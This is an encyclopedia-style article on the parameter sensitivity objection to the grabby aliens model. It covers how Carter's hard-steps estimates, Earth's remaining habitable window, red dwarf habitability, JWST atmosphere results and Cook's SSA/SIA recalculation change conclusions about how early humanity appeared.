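# The parameter sensitivity objection to the grabby aliens model

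## The grabby aliens model and the numbers it needs

The grabby aliens model is a statistical model of when technological civilizations arise in the universe and how they spread through it. The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors published it in 2021 to explain why humanity seems to have appeared very early in cosmic history, which they saw as a puzzle. They proposed that fast-expanding civilizations will soon fill space and prevent new ones from arising. The parameter sensitivity objection is that both the puzzle and the solution depend on loosely known numbers, and that changing these numbers within the range of reasonable opinion greatly changes the conclusions. The main ones are the number of improbable steps in evolution, how long planets stay habitable, which kinds of star can host advanced life, and how fast aliens expand.

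In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the Columbia astronomer Kipping (2026) argues that every added parameter makes an idea easier to dismiss, because readers can reject the whole idea over one doubtful assumption. Kipping's example is the grabby aliens model, where the doubtful assumption is an account of evolution that dates from the 1980s.

### Hard steps and the power law

The grabby aliens model builds on an argument by the physicist Carter (1983) in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*. Earth was nearly 5 billion years old when humans appeared, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in all. These figures are within a factor of about two of each other, which is odd because nothing obvious ties the pace of evolution to a star's fuel supply. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills,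 Macalady and colleagues, 2024) describes the three cases Carter considered. If evolution typically needs far less time than the Sun allows, humans should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it typically needs about as long, the match is a coincidence. If it typically needs far longer, intelligent life fails to evolve in time on nearly all planets, and where it does evolve, it tends to appear late in the time allowed, roughly as humans did. Carter settled on the third case.

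The long wait comes from hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Carter illustrates this with a die in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Rolling two sixes in a row is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with only a dozen.

Suppose a single hard step has an average waiting time of a years, and a planet stays habitable for T years, where T is much smaller than a. The chance of completing the step in time is about T/a, so doubling the time doubles the chance. With n hard steps, all n must happen in order within T years. Each step contributes a factor of T divided by its own waiting time, and only one of the n! possible orderings counts, so the chance of completing them all is about Tⁿ / (n! × a₁a₂…aₙ). Nobody knows the waiting times, but they cancel when we compare two planets, so the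 ratio of the planets' chances is about the ratio of their habitable periods raised to the power n.

With one hard step (n = 1), a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is 10 times as likely to produce advanced life as one that stays habitable for 5 billion. With three steps it is 1,000 times as likely, and with six, a million times. If some handicap ruined 999 of every 1,000 long-lived planets, the long-lived group would still have a thousandfold advantage per planet at n = 6, but no advantage at n = 3.

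Other kinds of step don't change the exponent. A try-once step, which allows only one attempt, reduces the number of planets that succeed but doesn't affect when they do. A fixed delay shortens T. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, point out that cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cancer typically needs six or seven rare mutations in one cell, and the timing of cases follows the power law. So the formula itself is sound, but critics question whether evolution on Earth had hard steps and, if so, how many.

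Carter's model can also be used to estimate n. On the few planets that complete all the hard steps, each step takes an equal share of the habitable window on average, however much the steps differ in difficulty, and so does the time left after the last one. The last step therefore falls, on average, a fraction n/(n+1) of the way through the window. This means n can be estimated from how much longer Earth can support complex life. Carter at first inferred one or two hard steps from a remaining window of about 5 billion years, then raised the figure to between four and eight when climate research cut the estimated window to about 1 billion.

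### From one planet to all of them

Hanson and colleagues carried Carter's rule from one planet to the whole population of planets. They use "planet power" for the exponent n as it applies to a single planet, which is roughly the number of hard steps. Their Equation 1 gives the relative frequency with which advanced life arrives at each cosmic date t, on the assumption that no civilization ever gets in another's way:

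α(t) = q ∫ (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ × ϱ(b) × [H(L̄) − H(t − b)] db

The integral runs over b, the date when a star forms, from t − L̄ to t. If t is smaller than L̄, it starts at the Big Bang instead.

- ϱ(b) is the rate at which stars suitable for advanced life form at date b. Star formation in general peaked about 4 billion years after the Big Bang, but Hanson and colleagues put the peak for suitable stars at 12 billion, because nearby stellar explosions made the early universe dangerous. They let the rate decay over 2, 4 or 8 billion years.
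- (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ is the power law. A planet's cumulative chance grows as its age to the n, so its chance per year grows as its age to the n − 1.
- H is the distribution of planet lifetimes, and the bracket picks out the share of planets that are still habitable at age t − b and whose total lifetime stays below L̄. Small stars are both more numerous and longer-lived than large ones, so H grows roughly as the square root of lifetime.
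- L̄ is the maximum habitable lifetime, the longest time any planet is assumed to stay suitable for advanced life.
- q only scales the curve so that the total comes to one.

The cutoff at L̄ completely excludes any planet with a potential lifetime above L̄, even for its first few billion years. Hanson and colleagues vary L̄ from 5 billion years, about Earth's habitable span, to 20 trillion, the lifetime of the smallest stars. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, so choosing L̄ largely means deciding whether the planets of small, dim red dwarfs can host advanced life.

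### How early humans look

Earliness is the rank of today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, among all the arrival dates that Equation 1 gives. A rank of 1% means 99% of advanced life arrives later.

Hanson and colleagues find that this rank is below 10.6% under every setting they tried for a planet power of 6 and a maximum lifetime of 10 billion years. For a power of 3 and a maximum of 15 billion years, it is below 10%. For a power of 2 and 20 billion years, it is below 8.4%, or 12.4% if larger stars get extra weight in proportion to the cube of their mass. Once the maximum lifetime passes a trillion years, the rank drops below 1% at every power without this weighting, and at powers above 1.5 with it. Changes in the star formation curve affect the rank much less.

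These figures do not match the paper's abstract, where Hanson and colleagues write that over 99% of advanced life comes after today "unless n < 3 and max planet duration <50Gyr". Read literally, the exception requires both conditions. A planet power of 6 with a 10-billion-year limit falls outside it, so the rank ought to be below 1%. But the bound in the body of the paper is 10.6%, and Equation 1 gives about 9% at the central settings (a 4-billion-year decay, no extra weight on larger stars). One hard step with a limit of 60 billion years also falls outside the exception, and there the equation gives about 8%. Changing "and" to "or" would fix both cases. At a power of 3 and a limit of 50 billion years, where the two thresholds meet, the rank is about 0.3%. The version published in *The Astrophysical Journal* has the same wording.

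Hanson has since stated the exception in other ways. In the blog post *Humans Are Early*, he says the puzzle goes away only if both numbers are very low. In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, his reply to a later recalculation, he says a low value of either is enough. Neither version is quite right, because the two inputs have different effects. A short maximum lifetime by itself keeps the rank near 10%, even with six hard steps. But with a single hard step and no extra weight on larger stars, humans still rank in the first 1% if trillion-year planets count. This difference matters because a rank of 9% is a one-in-eleven coincidence, which hardly calls for an explanation involving aliens, while a rank of 0.1% would call for one.

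Another calculation in the paper counts against a high number of hard steps. If there were many, most advanced life that exists by now should have come from stars older than the Sun, since those have had more time. The high powers that make humans look early among all civilizations therefore make the Sun look unusually late among the stars that have produced civilizations so far. For maximum lifetimes above about 20 billion years, fewer than about 10% of those stars formed as late as the Sun did, unless the planet power is about 4 or less. Hanson and colleagues take this as an argument either for lower powers or for panspermia, the idea that life reached Earth from an older planet with some hard steps already completed.

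### The deadline and the three fitted numbers

The grabby aliens model adds something Equation 1 leaves out, the effect of one civilization on another. A grabby civilization expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls, lasts, and stops other civilizations like ours from arising there. Once such civilizations have filled space, nobody like us can arise any more, so the comparison excludes the latecomers of the next trillion years, who made humans look early. Among the remaining arrivals, 13.8 billion years is an ordinary date. This deadline effect only changes which arrivals humans are compared with, so it involves no influence of the future on the past.

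Hanson and colleagues simulate the model by placing possible civilizations at random points in space, drawing a starting date for each from a power law, and deleting any that would start in a place an earlier civilization had already expanded into. Three numbers determine the pattern of civilizations that remain.

The volume power is the exponent n for a galaxy-sized region of space, where the chance that a grabby civilization has started by date t goes as (t/k)ⁿ. Hanson and colleagues estimate it from the durations of stages in Earth's history, taking 6 as their middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. It is usually somewhat higher than the planet power. They estimate the timescale k from today's date. They assume that humans have some chance of becoming grabby within about 10 million years, so they treat our date as a typical starting date, equally likely to hold any rank among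 the others. They estimate the expansion speed s, the speed at which all grabby civilizations spread, from the absence of visibly altered regions in the sky, which is strong evidence against speeds below about a third of lightspeed c.

Hanson (2021) announced the preprint in *An Adventure*, quoting the claim that data can pin down each of the model's three parameters to within roughly a factor of four. This overstates the precision for the power, because the range from 3 to 12 already spans a factor of four and the simulations also simplify the expansion of the universe, which has been speeding up for the past few billion years. Hanson and colleagues estimate in the same paper that this simplification understates the effective volume power by about a factor of three. They also find that a simple power law approximates Equation 1 poorly if humans are among the earliest grabby civilizations,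 unless the planet power is very high, or is fairly high and planet lifetimes are long.

The paper gives detailed results for two fits, one with a volume power of 6 and a speed of c/2, the other with a power of 12 and a speed of 3c/4.

| Billions of years | n = 6, s = c/2 | n = 12, s = 3c/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting dates of grabby civilizations, middle half | 15.25 to 21.24 | 13.46 to 16.02 |
| Wait until meeting another, 1st percentile | 0.019 | 0.006 |
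| Wait until meeting another, 25th percentile | 0.488 | 0.188 |
| Wait until meeting another, 75th percentile | 2.226 | 0.882 |

The second fit shortens the typical wait by a factor of about 2.5, nearly all of it due to the change in the power. In the model, slower expansion puts civilizations closer together but doesn't change the time between a civilization's start and its meeting another. Speed has a much larger effect on size, because the number of galaxies a civilization ends up with grows as the cube of its speed. Going from c/2 to 3c/4 more than triples that number. The abstract's forecast of a meeting in 200 million to 2 billion years runs roughly from the lower quartile of the faster fit to the upper quartile of the slower one.

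Doubling the power changes the meeting time by a factor of 2.5, which is not alarming. The change is modest because today's date sets the timescale whatever the power is. Today's date does not fix earliness in this way, and changing the maximum planet lifetime can move humanity's rank from about 9% to a small fraction of 1%.

### Earliness and its explanation

Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that made a series on the model, told its viewers that anyone who strongly rejects it must either deny that humans are early or find a much better explanation for why we are, and critics have tried both.

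In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson quotes three objections from a video by Kipping. Two challenge the claim that humanity is early, on the grounds that we do not know that the hard-steps model is true and that red dwarf planets may not be habitable. Long-lived planets have an outsized advantage in producing advanced life only if there are hard steps, and most of the civilizations expected to arise after ours would be on red dwarf planets. Mills and colleagues also dispute the hard-steps model, proposing that there were no hard steps and that slow changes in Earth's environment determined when humans originated. Kipping's remaining objection is to the use of grabby aliens to explain why humanity is early. Kipping argues that if aliens always travel at close to lightspeed, no experiment could ever show the hypothesis to be false.

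A reader who commented on Hanson's announcement made the related point that an empty sky is evidence about how fast grabby aliens move only if one already accepts that they exist, and that it should also lower confidence that they do. This is fair, because the three-parameter fit describes what grabby civilizations would be like if they exist, and the argument that they exist relies on humanity's apparent earliness.

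Kipping's own recent work shows that the reverse dependence is weaker. It models expansion across the cosmos with a constant launch rate and no hard steps. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the fronts move at a tenth of lightspeed, half the universe is full by today even if only about one galaxy in a million has ever launched an expansion. Kipping uses this result mainly to limit how common such launches can be, whereas Hanson and colleagues needed humanity's earliness to argue that they happen at all.

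## What Earth's history says about the number of hard steps

Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from two periods of time. The first is the time left before Earth can no longer support complex life. They put it at 1.1 billion years, citing a 2021 study by Ozaki and Reinhard of how long Earth's atmosphere will keep its oxygen. The second is the time between Earth becoming habitable and life appearing, which they put at 0.4 billion years, with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 billion.

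Hanson and colleagues take Earth's whole habitable window to be 5.4 billion years. If e hard steps happened on Earth, the steps split the window into e + 1 gaps, which should average 5.4/(e + 1) billion years each. Setting that average to 1.1 billion years gives e = 3.9. Setting it to 0.4 billion years gives e = 12.5, or anything from 5.7 to 26 over the range of dates. Hanson and colleagues conclude that a middle estimate should be at least 6.

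### From steps on Earth to the volume power

The volume power can differ from e in several ways. Hanson and colleagues list corrections in both directions and settle on a middle value of 6.

Delays lower the estimated number of hard steps because they leave less time for them. With 1.1 billion years left, every 1.1 billion years of delay lowers the estimate by one. Hard steps outside Earth's history raise it. Panspermia would add some, which Hanson and colleagues find plausible because even the simplest known life is enormously complex. Others may still lie between humans and a grabby civilization. A single transition can also count as several steps, as in their example of a species that needs the right eye, hand, leg and stomach at once. If the number of available designs for each part grows steadily, the chance of getting the whole set rises as time to the power of the number of parts.

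The largest correction comes from the expansion of space. Hanson and colleagues run their simulations in a time coordinate that compensates for this expansion. If cosmic distances grow as time to the power m, a power of n in ordinary time becomes n/(1 − m) in that coordinate. Most of their runs use m = 2/3, which triples the power. Using m = 0.9, to imitate the faster growth of recent cosmic history, multiplies it by ten, so the standard runs understate the effective power by a factor of about three.

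With this correction, two hard steps on Earth, multiplied by three, give an effective volume power of about 6, so such a low count would barely change the forecasts of when civilizations meet. It would still weaken the earliness argument, because that argument depends on the planet power, which the expansion of space does not affect.

### How long Earth has left

Since 4.3 billion years of the window have passed, the estimate from the last gap is 4.3 divided by the number of billions of years remaining. Half a billion years left would imply 8.6 hard steps. Mills and colleagues cite a range of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, which gives between 4.3 and 2.3 steps.

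The window closes because the Sun is slowly brightening. As Earth warms, rainwater dissolves silicate rock faster, and this weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air. Land plants eventually die from heat or lack of carbon dioxide, and the animals that depend on them die too. In most older models, lack of carbon dioxide kills the plants in about a billion years.

Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, extend the estimated remaining lifetime of plants on land to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years. Recent data suggest that weathering depends less on temperature than older models assumed, so carbon dioxide falls more slowly. Graham and colleagues also let plants survive on 2.9 parts per million of carbon dioxide instead of 10, and at 65°C instead of 50°C. The higher temperature limit comes from a grass that withstood weeks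 of daily exposure to soil that hot, but only with the help of a fungus carrying a virus. If weathering is very sensitive to temperature, their model gives as little as 0.55 billion years. Applying their longest estimate to Carter's model, they get 2.4 hard steps, where earlier authors had found four or five. They name Hanson and colleagues among those who may have overestimated how difficult intelligent life is to produce.

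Later work mostly supports the longer window. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, include the weathering of seafloor rock, which shortens the window by about 300 million years if it responds strongly to temperature. They also let volcanic carbon dioxide emissions vary at random. This result gives weaker support, because with variation like that of the past billion years, they say only that the window has a less than 50% chance of falling below 1 billion years.

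*Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a three-dimensional climate model, which warms less than simpler ones as the Sun brightens. If weathering holds the temperature steady, plants last another 1.35 billion years under the traditional limit of 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide, or 1.84 billion if some can live on 1 part per million. If carbon dioxide stays at today's level and heat is the limit, they last 1.68 to 1.87 billion years. But Haqq-Misra and Wolf note that in another three-dimensional model, a runaway greenhouse starts to boil away the oceans after only about 1.1 billion years, which would bring the estimate back to 3.9 steps.

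These are estimates of how long plants can survive, while Carter's model uses the time during which a species like ours could still evolve. That time may end long before only the hardiest plants remain. The estimate of about 2.3 steps is therefore a minimum for this method, and the true number could be 3 or 4 even if Graham and colleagues are right about plants. Tristan Cook, who later recalculated human earliness, objects to the method itself because using the remaining window requires a different reference class from the rest of the argument.

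### How little the gaps can tell

The gaps in Carter's model vary widely around their average, so matching one observed gap to that average gives a number of steps that looks more precise than it is. A likelihood calculation shows how weak the evidence is. If n hard steps are all completed within the window, the chance that the last one is completed before a fraction x of the window has passed is xⁿ. The probability density at x is nxⁿ⁻¹. If a fraction f of the window is left when intelligent life appears, x is 1 − f, and the likelihood of n steps is n(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹.

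With 1.1 of 5.4 billion years left, the fraction of time remaining, f, is 0.204. The likelihood is 1.0 for one step, 2.0 for four steps and 0.98 for twelve. Four steps fits best, but its likelihood is only about twice that at either end of the range, so the evidence would barely change anyone's estimate of the number of steps.

The gap before life appeared adds information if the origin of life was the first hard step. If g is that gap as a fraction of the window, the likelihood becomes n(n − 1)(1 − f − g)ⁿ⁻². With g = 0.074, it peaks near n = 6 or 7. The table gives each likelihood as a fraction of the highest value in its column, for a remaining window of either 1.1 or 1.86 billion years. A single hard step is impossible in the last two columns, because the origin of life and the arrival of humans would have to be the same event.

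| Hard steps | Last gap only, 1.1 left | Last gap only, 1.86 left | Both gaps, 1.1 left | Both gaps, 1.86 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

A longer window mainly makes high numbers of hard steps less likely. Twelve steps become about six times less likely than three, while anything from one to six remains plausible. The case against two steps comes almost entirely from the first gap, so it disappears if the origin of life was not a hard step. If it was, that gap makes two steps about four times less likely than seven with the shorter window, and two and a half times less likely than five with the longer one.

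### Whether the origin of life was a hard step

Recent evidence has pushed back estimates of when life began. Fossils from Greenland show that life existed 3.7 billion years ago, and carbon isotopes suggest it existed 4.1 billion years ago. A 2024 genetic study by Moody and colleagues dates the last common ancestor of everything now alive to about 4.2 billion years ago. Earth had oceans by 4.4 billion years ago, so these dates leave gaps of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 billion years. Putting these gaps into the formula Hanson and colleagues use gives about 7, 17 and 26 hard steps. A simpler explanation for such a short gap is that life starts readily on a planet like Earth.

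Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, finds odds of at least 13 to 1 that life starts quickly rather than slowly relative to Earth's habitable lifespan. If Earth stays habitable for another 1.8 billion years, the odds are 15 to 1. He cautions that the genetic date for early life may be wrong and that planets like Earth may be very rare.

Kipping's calculation assumes that the evolution of intelligence was the only slow process after the origin of life. The odds then equal the habitable lifespan divided by twice the time life took to appear. If four hard steps followed, life would have needed an earlier start for us to be here, so an early start would be less surprising even if life rarely begins. Extending the calculation to that case means dividing by roughly five times the time life took to appear, and the odds fall to between 5 and 6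 to 1. So the more hard steps someone already believes in, the less this evidence should persuade them that the origin of life was not a hard step.

Graham and colleagues find a similar dependence with a significance test. They take 36 million years as the shortest gap the evidence allows. A gap that short would be surprising at the usual 5% level if life's origin were the first of two hard steps with 1.86 billion years remaining, but not if it were the first of five with 1 billion remaining. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) treats a reasoner's own existence and circumstances as part of the data, and also concludes that an early start does not rule out life being rare.

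Whitmire goes further in the other direction. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), Whitmire argues that life on Earth is evidence that life starts easily, because Earth was just another lifeless planet of its kind before life began. But we consider Earth because we live on it, not because we picked it out before life began, and we would live on a planet where life had begun no matter how rarely that happens.

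### The case for no hard steps

In 2021 Hanson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred. But *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) had already criticized Carter's argument for assuming that environments stay uniform and that life progresses steadily towards intelligence. Mills and colleagues published a fuller alternative in *Science Advances* in February 2025.

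Mills and colleagues survey the hard steps that earlier authors proposed and keep the five most popular: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex (eukaryotic) cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. They give three other reasons an event can look unique.

- Evidence disappears. A transition may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures around 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants. Only three such species are known, against more than 500,000 species of land plants. Had they lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out.
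- The first lineage to succeed can fill the available niche and outcompete any newcomer. The first oxygen-producing bacteria may have done this to potential rivals.
- Success can destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen to get started, and its descendants filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

They also question whether humans are unique in the relevant way. Many animals use tools and solve problems, and our ancestors may have driven out other human species that could have developed technology.

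Mills and colleagues propose that even if none of the steps was improbable, humans could have taken more than 4 billion years to appear because the environment allowed each step only after a certain date. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen for the first 52% of Earth's history, which ruled out complex cells and animals. Oxygen settled near modern levels only about 400 million years ago. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's level, judging by the highest permanent settlements, and open fires need about 88%. On this account, Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9% of its history.

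In Hanson and colleagues' terms, this is one very long delay. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and has 1.1 billion years left, the last-gap formula gives about a third of a hard step. Long-lived planets would then lose the large advantage that makes humanity look early.

The evidence for the windows is uneven. Oxygen explains why humans could not have appeared much earlier, but there may have been enough of it for animals hundreds of millions of years before they arose. It cannot explain the timing of the first two steps, since both happened before there was oxygen in the air. Mills and colleagues suggest that the early oceans may have been too hot for photosynthesis, at over 70°C, though many climate modelers think they were much cooler. Their argument also requires that oxygen was likely to rise in the time available. They argue that this rise followed more or less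 inevitably from photosynthesis, but accept that if it did not, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological. They say they have not falsified the hard-steps model.

The spacing of the five candidates does not settle the matter either. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by no more than a factor of two or three, and Mills and colleagues accept that this favors hard steps. But Carter's model makes gaps equal only on average. In a typical case their standard deviation would be around 80% of the mean, while for the candidates it is between a quarter and a half. The candidates are more evenly spaced than the model would typically produce, and some earlier authors had already used even spacing as a test for hard steps.

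Telescope observations may eventually show which of the two accounts is right. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare on Earth-like planets. If photosynthesis is the obstacle, many such planets should have life but few should have oxygen. If there are no hard steps, most older Earth-like planets should have oxygen-rich atmospheres, and signs of technology should be common too.

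### Coincidence and the empty sky

In the video that Hanson quotes in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Kipping similarly says that Earth's environment changes on a timescale linked to the Sun's, and that intelligence may be inevitable after a few billion years if it brings an evolutionary advantage. He also objects that Hanson's model assumes the same number of hard steps on every planet. Hanson replies that even if many paths lead to intelligence, one number of steps is probably far more common than the rest, because steps vary so widely in difficulty.

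Hanson has two replies to the claim that there were no hard steps. The first is that without them, we again have no explanation for the coincidence in our timing that Carter introduced hard steps to explain.

The size of the coincidence depends on how likely one thought each possible delay was beforehand. Humans arrived in the last fifth of a 5.4-billion-year window. If the delay was equally likely to end at any point in the window, the chance of arriving that late is 20%. If the delay was equally likely to be of any order of magnitude from 10 million years to the full window, the chance is about 4%. Mills and colleagues would say that geological change on this scale takes billions of years anyway. Starting the second calculation at 1 billion years raises the chance to about 14%, which is high enough that hard steps aren't needed to explain the late arrival.

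Hanson's other reply is stronger. The observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars. If intelligence is nearly inevitable on planets like Earth, and such planets are not extraordinarily rare, there should be an enormous number of civilizations. We see no sign that any has spread across space, so the chance that a civilization expands visibly would have to be tiny. Kipping accepts that conclusion. Hanson finds it hard to believe, because interstellar travel looks feasible and the pressures to expand seem obvious. He also thinks such a tiny chance would be very bad news about humanity's future.

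This reply shows that something between lifeless matter and a visible civilization must be very unlikely, but the obstacle need not be a hard step. Hanson says he could more easily believe that planets like Earth are very rare, or that early life nearly always fails at some try-once step. Either would explain why we see no other civilizations, but would not favor long-lived planets the way hard steps do.

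## Planets of long-lived stars and the recalculation of human earliness

Hard steps make humanity look very early only if some planets stay habitable for much longer than Earth. About three-quarters of stars are red dwarfs (M dwarfs), and the smallest burn for 10 to 20 trillion years. If their planets stay habitable for that long, nearly all the time available for evolution lies in the future.

The power law overstates the advantage of planets of long-lived stars when lifetimes differ enormously. Kipping (2021), in *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox*, gives the example of a planet with a 5% chance of becoming inhabited. If a star that lives 100 times longer multiplied that chance by 100, the result would be 500%. The power law therefore holds only while success stays unlikely. With five hard steps that each take 75 billion years on average, a planet like Earth has about one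 chance in 100 million of completing them in 5 billion years. A planet that stays habitable for 5 trillion years is almost certain to complete them. Its advantage is a factor of about 100 million, which is still huge but far less than the 10¹⁵ that the power law gives.

### Red dwarfs as hosts for advanced life

Kipping's second criticism of the grabby aliens model, in his 2024 video, is that red dwarf planets may not be able to host creatures like us. If they can't, that would explain both why we appeared so early and why our star is not a red dwarf. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb separately suggested in the same month that planets of small stars may not be able to host life for long. These planets have to orbit very close to their star to stay warm, which exposes them to flares and radiation that can strip away an atmosphere.

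In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson accepts that this is possible but considers it far from obvious. He says ocean worlds are very common and seem immune to most of the problems that small stars cause. But an ocean world could have life without ever having technology, since fire needs dry land. Hanson's view that one number of steps will dominate, even if many evolutionary paths lead to intelligence, doesn't fully answer this problem. If life on an ocean world needs different steps from life on Earth, the waiting times no longer cancel in a comparison of the two, and a longer lifetime does not guarantee more civilizations.

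Hanson also concedes that small stars have a smaller share of the metabolism that planets could support. If the number of chances evolution gets is proportional to biological activity, lower activity slows each hard step proportionally, and a planet's chance of completing n hard steps is proportional to (activity × time)ⁿ. A planet with ten times Earth's habitable window and a tenth of its activity would then have no advantage over Earth, whatever the number of steps. Lower activity could therefore cancel the advantage of orange dwarfs, which are somewhat smaller than the Sun and last 15 to 30 billion years. A planet that lasts 5 trillion years would lose its advantage only if its activity were about a thousandth of Earth's.

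Geology may impose a tighter limit, because the geological activity that keeps a planet's surface habitable may stop as its interior cools. Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, cites estimates that this happens after 5 to 10 billion years, in which case a longer-lived star would give its planets no extra time. When he simulates planets that stay habitable for at most 10 billion years, the last observers arise about 70 billion years after the Big Bang, instead of 10 trillion. Equation 1 cannot represent this case, because its cutoff removes the planets of longer-lived stars instead of shortening their habitable windows.

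### What telescopes have found

The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) can test whether these planets have atmospheres. One method measures how much infrared light disappears when a planet passes behind its star. A bare rock has a very hot day side, so the drop is large. An atmosphere makes the drop smaller by carrying heat to the night side or, if it contains carbon dioxide, by absorbing some of the light. *A Climate-Constrained Bayesian Inverse Method for JWST Rocky Exoplanet Eclipse Spectra* (2026) lists nine relatively cool rocky planets (below about 430°C) with published measurements of this kind. Seven of them look broadly like bare rock. Even with an atmosphere, most of the nine would be poor places for life because of the heat.

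The other method looks for gases that absorb starlight as the planet crosses in front of its star. For GJ 1132 b, which receives 19 times as much light as Earth, *Atmospheric Retrieval of Combined JWST, HST, and Ground-Based Observations* (2026) rules out thick atmospheres of all the compositions tested. Results for cooler planets are less clear. According to *Biosignature detectability on transiting habitable worlds with ELT/ANDES* (2026), the data for TRAPPIST-1 d count against a cloudless, Earth-like atmosphere, while TRAPPIST-1 e could still have a mostly nitrogen atmosphere. An August review, *Exploration of Exoplanet Atmospheres with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026), reports no definitive sign of an atmosphere on any rocky planet cooler than the molten "lava worlds".

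LHS 1140 b, which has 5.6 times Earth's mass and orbits in the habitable zone of an old, quiet red dwarf, briefly seemed to be an exception. In July 2026, Cherubim, Vissapragada and colleagues (2026), in *Helium escaping from the atmosphere of a nearby rocky exoplanet*, reported helium streaming off the planet during a 2024 transit, though they saw none in 2025. In August, Bennett, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *No Helium Detected in LHS 1140 b from Four JWST NIRISS/SOSS Transits*, found none in four transits between 2023 and 2026. They say the first detection may be spurious, although they cannot exclude helium that appears in half of transits or fewer. *No Persistent Helium Absorption in LHS 1140 b* (2026) reported a similar result. The planet may still have another kind of atmosphere. Its density suggests that it is either a small gas planet or an ocean world of the sort Hanson has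 in mind, with water making up 9 to 19% of it.

These results help Kipping's case, but most of the planets observed so far are the ones least likely to have kept their air. JWST's ongoing 500-hour Rocky Worlds survey concentrates on more temperate ones. Even finding many planets without air would not remove the earliness puzzle if there are many hard steps. With the hundred-million-fold advantage in the example above, red dwarf planets would produce most civilizations even if only one in a million stayed habitable for trillions of years. Detecting air on a planet also would not show how long the planet will keep it.

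### The Sun as evidence

In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping also tries to settle whether small stars can host observers, using the facts that we live 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang and orbit a star of the Sun's mass. In his model, there are no hard steps, and every star above some minimum mass is equally likely to host observers once it is 3 billion years old. He finds that these facts are about 1,600 times more probable if small stars have no observers than if all stars can have them. If planets last 10 billion years, he puts the minimum mass above 0.34 solar masses with 95% confidence, which excludes about two-thirds of all stars.

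Kipping also tests a deadline like the one grabby aliens would impose, modeled as a single date after which no new observers arise. The deadline can explain why we are early, but not why we orbit the Sun rather than a red dwarf, because red dwarfs already outnumber Sun-like stars. It fits these two facts about 70 times worse than the hypothesis that observers arise only around stars above a minimum mass.

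That factor probably counts too heavily against the deadline. Kipping scores each hypothesis by the density of observers it predicts at exactly the Sun's mass, which favors a minimum mass just below the Sun's. Hanson finds our star only modestly surprising, given how much of the potential metabolism belongs to larger stars. Kipping notes that someone might consider a universe with life around every star far more likely to begin with, because it would contain far more observers, but he thinks such a strong preference would make evidence almost irrelevant.

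### Cook's recalculation

Researchers in anthropic reasoning, the study of what we can infer from our own existence, have long disagreed about whether a hypothesis should be considered more probable because it implies more observers. A reference class is the set of observers or civilizations from which we treat ourselves as a random draw. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in your reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, which favours hypotheses with more observers like you.

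Suppose a region of space contains either one civilization, which is like ours, or 1,000, of which 100 are like ours. SSA favours the first hypothesis by ten to one, because all of its civilizations are like ours, compared with a tenth under the second. SIA favours the second by 100 to one.

Hanson and colleagues implicitly use SSA. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2022, compares the two rules and treats eight inputs as uncertain. Four concern evolution: the number of hard steps, their typical difficulty, the total length of any delays, and the chance of passing every try-once step. Two concern habitability: the maximum habitable lifetime, and how soon the early universe became safe for life. The other two are the share of civilizations that become grabby and their expansion speed.

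Cook uses three sets of starting probabilities, or priors, with different median numbers of hard steps: zero for the "bullish" prior, one for the "balanced" and three for the "bearish". Under the balanced prior, there is about an even chance that fewer than one civilization arises in a volume the size of the observable universe. Cook then updates on humanity's arrival date, Earth having been habitable for about 4.5 billion years with about 1 billion left, and the absence of visible grabby civilizations. The table gives the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

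| Prior | SSA, all observers | SSA, observers in civilizations like ours | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullish | 68% | 64% | under 0.1% |
| Balanced | 89% | 85% | under 0.1% |
| Bearish | 95% | 92% | under 0.1% |

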